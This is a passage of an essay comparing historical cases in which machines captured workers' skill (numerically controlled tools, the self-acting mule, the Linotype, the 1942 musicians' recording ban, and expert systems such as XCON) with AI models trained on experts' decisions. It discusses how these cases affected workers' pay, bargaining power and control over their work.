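Numerical control didn't remove the need for skill either. Drills wander, cutters wear down and castings vary, so somebody who understood metal had to watch the machine and correct it. Many employers put unskilled people on the new machines, found this was a mistake, and upgraded the job. Some paid their best machinists extra but kept the job's lower official grade, apparently hoping it would one day need less skill.

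Operators in some shops also found a new way to set their own pace, by turning the speed dial down to 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Managers sometimes responded by programming the machines at 130% of the intended speed, so that an operator who chose 70% would still run at 91%. Other managers locked the dials, but then nobody could make the adjustments that good parts required.

Workers using the same kind of machine could have very different amounts of control. By the late 1970s, machine tools had small computers that let operators change the program. GE's factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, didn't allow this and often locked the controls. Operators at a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, routinely rewrote programs, and one programmer there told Noble that "the operator knows best". Once a programmer had approved the improved versions, the operators saved them for later use.

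Kongsberg had an unusually strong union. In 1971, the Norwegian metalworkers' union hired researchers from a government computing centre to study new technology for it, without the employers' involvement. The local branch later appointed a "data shop steward", who examined each new system before the company installed it and looked for features that measured individual workers. Noble says this was rare even in Norway.

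Workers in small workshops may have fared as those at Kongsberg did, even without a union. In the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows both questioned how widely Noble's conclusions applied. Kuttner, who ran a tool company, wrote that aerospace plants like those Noble studied had fewer than 10% of numerical control installations. In a small shop, the same person could program the machine and cut the metal, which Kuttner called the opposite of deskilling. Fallows admired Noble's history but questioned its implication that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

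### The spinning mule

Cotton spinners in Lancashire kept their position for more than a century after engineers had automated the hardest part of their work. A spinning mule drew out and twisted cotton on hundreds of spindles at once, but the spinner had to push its heavy carriage back into place and guide the thread as it wound, which took strength and a practised touch. In the 1820s, mill owners who were tired of strikes asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that could do this by itself, and he patented the self-acting mule in 1825. The mill owned this machine, and its gearing reproduced movements that only spinners had been able to make, although nobody had recorded a particular spinner.

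Andrew Ure, a champion of the factory system, predicted in 1835 that the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, would break the spinners' power. The economic historian William Lazonick explained in a 1979 article why it didn't. Mills kept a senior man, now called a minder, in charge of each pair of mules. He adjusted the machines, and he recruited, supervised and paid the assistants, called piecers, who joined broken threads. This arrangement suited the owners because it saved them from managing the piecers, and a strong union defended it.

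*Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick, 1981) mentions several failed attempts by mill owners and piecers to undermine the arrangement. Its comparison of pay in Oldham, a Lancashire spinning town, with pay in Massachusetts implies that in the 1890s an Oldham minder earned a little over twice as much as his senior assistant, the "big piecer". Many big piecers could have done the minder's job but waited years for a vacancy. The minders' extra pay therefore came less from scarce skill than from control over who got the job, and their assistants bore part of the cost.

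Minders also needed a way to stop owners from cutting piece rates whenever the machines improved. *When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman, 1995) describes the problem as a game. If the minders work hard and the owner keeps the rate, both gain. But the owner gains even more by cutting the rate once he has seen how much they can produce. If the minders expect a cut, they hold back, and both sides do worse than if he had kept the rate.

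Lancashire solved this with printed lists that fixed the price for each grade of yarn, size of mule and speed. The lists for the Bolton and Oldham districts set the earnings of 75% of Lancashire's spinners. They worked because the same owners and spinners dealt with one another for years in a small region, where everyone soon heard about a broken promise. From the middle of the century, spinners also moved between towns less often.

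Such lists mattered less in Fall River, Massachusetts, where spinners moved around more. Owners there kept cutting rates, yet Massachusetts spinners earned 32% more per hour than Oldham minders in 1891 and 44% more in 1897. Huberman attributes this to the many other jobs open to a strong, hard-working man in the United States. Being able to leave may have helped the spinners more than the lists helped the minders.

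Lancashire workers may also have received only a small share of the industry's gains. An 1893 agreement limited pay changes to one a year, of at most 5%. *Growth, Profits and Technological Choice* (Procter and Toms, 2000) finds that from 1896 to 1914 cotton companies made better profits than the rest of British industry, while their workers' real wages rose more slowly than other workers'. These figures cover cotton workers in general, so minders may have done better, but a group can keep its rank over its juniors for decades while its employers take most of the gains.

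Acemoglu and Johnson point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton textiles became one of the largest sectors of the British economy. Growing demand for cotton textiles did not by itself protect the weavers.

The minders' position lasted as long as the mule did. The main alternative, the ring frame, needed less skill. In 1913, 87% of American spindles were on ring frames, compared with 19% of British ones, according to *Industrial Organization and Technological Change* (Lazonick, 1983). Lazonick attributes Britain's slower switch to the industry's division into many small, specialised companies, while Procter and Toms say owners were making too much money from the mule to want to replace it. Britain had 43.7 million mule spindles in 1907 and 0.2 million in 1971, by which time hardly any minders were left.

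### Linotype and the printers

Until the 1880s, compositors assembled newspapers by hand, one metal letter at a time. The Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* began using in 1886, let an operator type at a keyboard and cast a whole line of type at once. One operator could replace several hand compositors. Publishers controlled the machines and could have hired typists to run them at lower wages.

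The printers' union, the International Typographical Union, accepted the Linotype, and by the end of the decade it was insisting that its members operate the machines at union rates. The economist George Barnett, who studied the change in the early 1900s, found that this cost publishers less than it might seem. The machine picked and spaced the letters, but the operator still had to read bad handwriting, correct punctuation and divide words properly, and trained compositors did this better than newcomers. Cheaper typesetting also led to bigger newspapers, so most compositors kept their jobs, often with shorter hours.

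The Linotype left compositors the expert part of their work, as accounting software later did for accounting clerks. Barnett also studied the automatic bottle-making machine, which needed no glassblowing skill. The glassblowers had a strong union too, which accepted pay cuts so that its members could compete with the machine, but they still lost most of the trade.

Printers even got paid for work that a copy had made unnecessary. Advertisers often sent the same advertisement to several newspapers as a mould, from which each paper could cast the type directly. Many union contracts required the paper's own printers to set the advertisement again anyway, and the paper then threw the result away. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that federal labour law didn't forbid this. Resetting the advertisements kept up printers' income but was of no use to anyone else. An equivalent today would be paying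 assessors to decide claims that a model had already decided.

Computers ended the arrangement. By the 1970s, a newspaper could produce type from what its reporters had typed, which left the operator with little to do. New York's newspaper printers had kept their position for almost ninety years after the first Linotype, but in 1974 they accepted automation in return for guaranteed jobs until retirement. This protected existing printers, but there was no longer a trade for new workers to enter.

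### The musicians' recording ban

The musicians' case is unusual because a recording could completely replace the musicians who made it. Once a band had recorded a song, radio stations and jukebox owners could play it for years without hiring a musician. The record company owned the recording, and most of the players had received a single fee for the session. Thousands of cinema musicians had already lost their jobs to sound films.

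On 1 August 1942, the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records. Nearly all professional instrumentalists in the United States belonged to it, so record companies couldn't hire others. But the companies knew the ban was coming and recorded as much as they could beforehand. They also reissued old recordings and backed singers, who weren't in the union, with choirs instead of bands. The union couldn't withdraw what its members had already recorded, just as an assessor can't take back twenty years of claims files.

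The recording ban worked slowly. Decca settled with the musicians' union in September 1943, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union for each record they sold, usually less than a cent for an ordinary one. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts. Live music didn't return to the places where jukeboxes had replaced it, but some of the income from recordings went to musicians whom recordings had put out of work.

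Congress objected to a union controlling money from employers and prohibited such funds in 1947. After the musicians' union imposed a second recording ban in 1948, the union and the record companies set up a new fund under an independent trustee.

The arrangement also divided musicians. The money often came from recordings by studio professionals in Los Angeles, but it paid for concerts that employed musicians all over the country. In the 1950s, the studio players protested that the union was giving away what they had earned, and in 1958 some of them formed a rival union. Three assessors who jointly owned their records could have the same argument if only one of them had trained the copy.

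### Expert systems

The nearest precedent for AI trained on expert judgement is the expert system, a type of program that many large companies tried in the 1980s. It stored an expert's judgement as rules of the form "if these things are true, then do this". A specialist called a knowledge engineer usually built one as follows:

1. The engineer read the manuals and interviewed the expert about how she made decisions.
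2. The engineer turned her answers into rules. For insurance, one might be: if the customer bought the policy less than a month before the accident, and there were no witnesses, then send the claim to an investigator.
3. The program applied the rules to real cases.
4. The expert looked for mistakes, and the engineer added or changed rules until she was satisfied.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON, one of the most successful expert systems. DEC built computers to order from thousands of components. Skilled employees had to check that each order included the right cables, cabinets and power supplies, and that everything would fit together. In 1978, John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on XCON to do these checks.

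McDermott started with manuals and a few days of interviews, and by the following spring his program had about 250 rules. In the autumn of 1979, six experts examined its results for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes in its knowledge. By the time he had corrected these, the program had about 750 rules. The experts had been able to describe their normal procedure, but they thought of many exceptions only when they saw the program handle one wrongly.

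DEC owned XCON and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But DEC kept introducing new products, and each one needed new rules. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. By comparison, Catrinescu assumes that only 3% of what AI has learned to do at work goes out of date each year.

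XCON replaced much of the checking but created steady work for people who understood both the products and the rules. A change to one rule could interfere with others, so the system became harder to maintain as it grew. The published accounts describe XCON's rules, mistakes and savings, but not what happened to the order checkers' pay. DEC was growing quickly, so it may have used the system to hire fewer people instead of bargaining harder with its existing staff.

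In the mid-1980s, Campbell Soup used an expert system to preserve the judgement of Aldo Cimino, who had looked after the company's giant sterilisers for more than forty years and was close to retirement. Engineers from Texas Instruments interviewed him and wrote roughly 150 rules for finding faults, which factory staff could use on an ordinary personal computer. The system could hardly weaken Cimino's own position, since he was leaving anyway, but his successor had less chance of becoming as hard to replace.

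Both systems worked because experts could put most of the relevant knowledge into words. An expert can say exactly which cable an order needs, but an experienced nurse who notices that a patient's colour looks wrong has nothing so definite to tell an interviewer. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called getting knowledge out of experts the field's bottleneck. Programs also failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. By the early 1990s, many companies had given up on systems that cost more to maintain than they saved.

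### Why the outcomes differed

The four questions have these answers in each case:

| | What the company captured | Who owned it | Could the work go on without the skilled worker? | Pay and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's time studies | Methods and times | Employer | Partly | Taylor claimed large raises; managers gained some control |
| Record-playback | The movements for one part | Employer | Only to repeat that part | Machinists kept both in the few British cases |
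| Numerical control | Little; programmers worked from drawings | Employer | Less often than managers hoped | Control moved to the office, except where workers could program |
| Self-acting mule | Moving the carriage and winding thread | Mill | Mills kept minders to adjust machines and supervise | Minders kept their rank, but owners gained more from growth |
| Linotype | Picking and spacing letters | Publisher | Not until computers arrived | Printers kept both for decades |
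| Music recordings | A whole performance | Record company | Yes | A royalty fund, but live jobs did not return |
| Expert systems | Rules from interviews | Usually the employer | Only with frequent updates | Little evidence |

A company owned the record or the machine in every case, so ownership can't explain why some workers did better than others. These cases also don't show what would have happened if workers had owned the record. The musicians came closest, winning a share of the income from recordings they didn't own.

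The skill a machine still required made a large difference to workers' bargaining power. Printers and glassblowers both had strong unions, but the Linotype worked best with a trained compositor, while the bottle machine didn't need a glassblower. Machinists kept some control of their pace, even where managers tried to remove it, because the programs that ran their tools couldn't produce good parts alone.

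A union could add to this advantage and sometimes preserve a job's pay after the skill became less scarce. The minders did so by deciding when their assistants could move up, and the printers by reserving keyboard work for union members. Preserving pay was much harder once a machine could do the whole job. The musicians had to bargain over the recordings instead of the work, which took more than two years even though almost everyone in their profession belonged to the union.

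Growing demand helped the printers but did little for the weavers. It seems to have protected skilled workers only when the extra work still required them. Good jobs elsewhere could help just as much. The spinners of Fall River, for example, could leave when an owner cut their pay rate.

These patterns come from a few well-known cases, several of which historians chose because the outcome was surprising. Workers who lost their trade quickly and without a fight have attracted less attention, so these cases may make skilled workers look more successful than they usually were.

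### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

The limit Feigenbaum described is weaker now, because AI models can learn from an expert's past decisions without an interview. A copy still needs updating, but the expert's daily corrections can provide some of the updates, whereas DEC had to rewrite rules by hand.

A model can also handle cases that its expert never saw. GE's tape could only copy the same part, and a gramophone record could only replay the same song, so the company needed a skilled person again whenever it wanted something new. A claims model gives an answer for every new claim, although the answer may be wrong if the claim is unlike those it learned from.

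Musicians could refuse to be recorded more easily than most experts can today. A record company couldn't make a record without a band in the studio, but an assessor creates training data whenever she settles a claim on the insurer's computer. She is also less likely to belong to a union, since only about 6% of American private-sector workers do.

What one company learns can now reach its competitors much faster. Work done on spinning mules in Bolton did not improve the mules in Oldham, and each factory had to buy its own machines and fit them into its building. An AI company can use one customer's data to improve a model, if the contract allows it, and supply the new version to all its other customers the same week. Offices may still take years to reorganise their work around AI, as factories did with their machines.

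The tasks left for skilled people may change faster too. Operating a Linotype took much the same skills in 1950 as in 1890, so a young printer could expect those skills to last a whole career. If a model handles the easy claims and an assessor moves on to the difficult ones, she can't count on her skills lasting that long, because the model may learn from how she settles the difficult claims.
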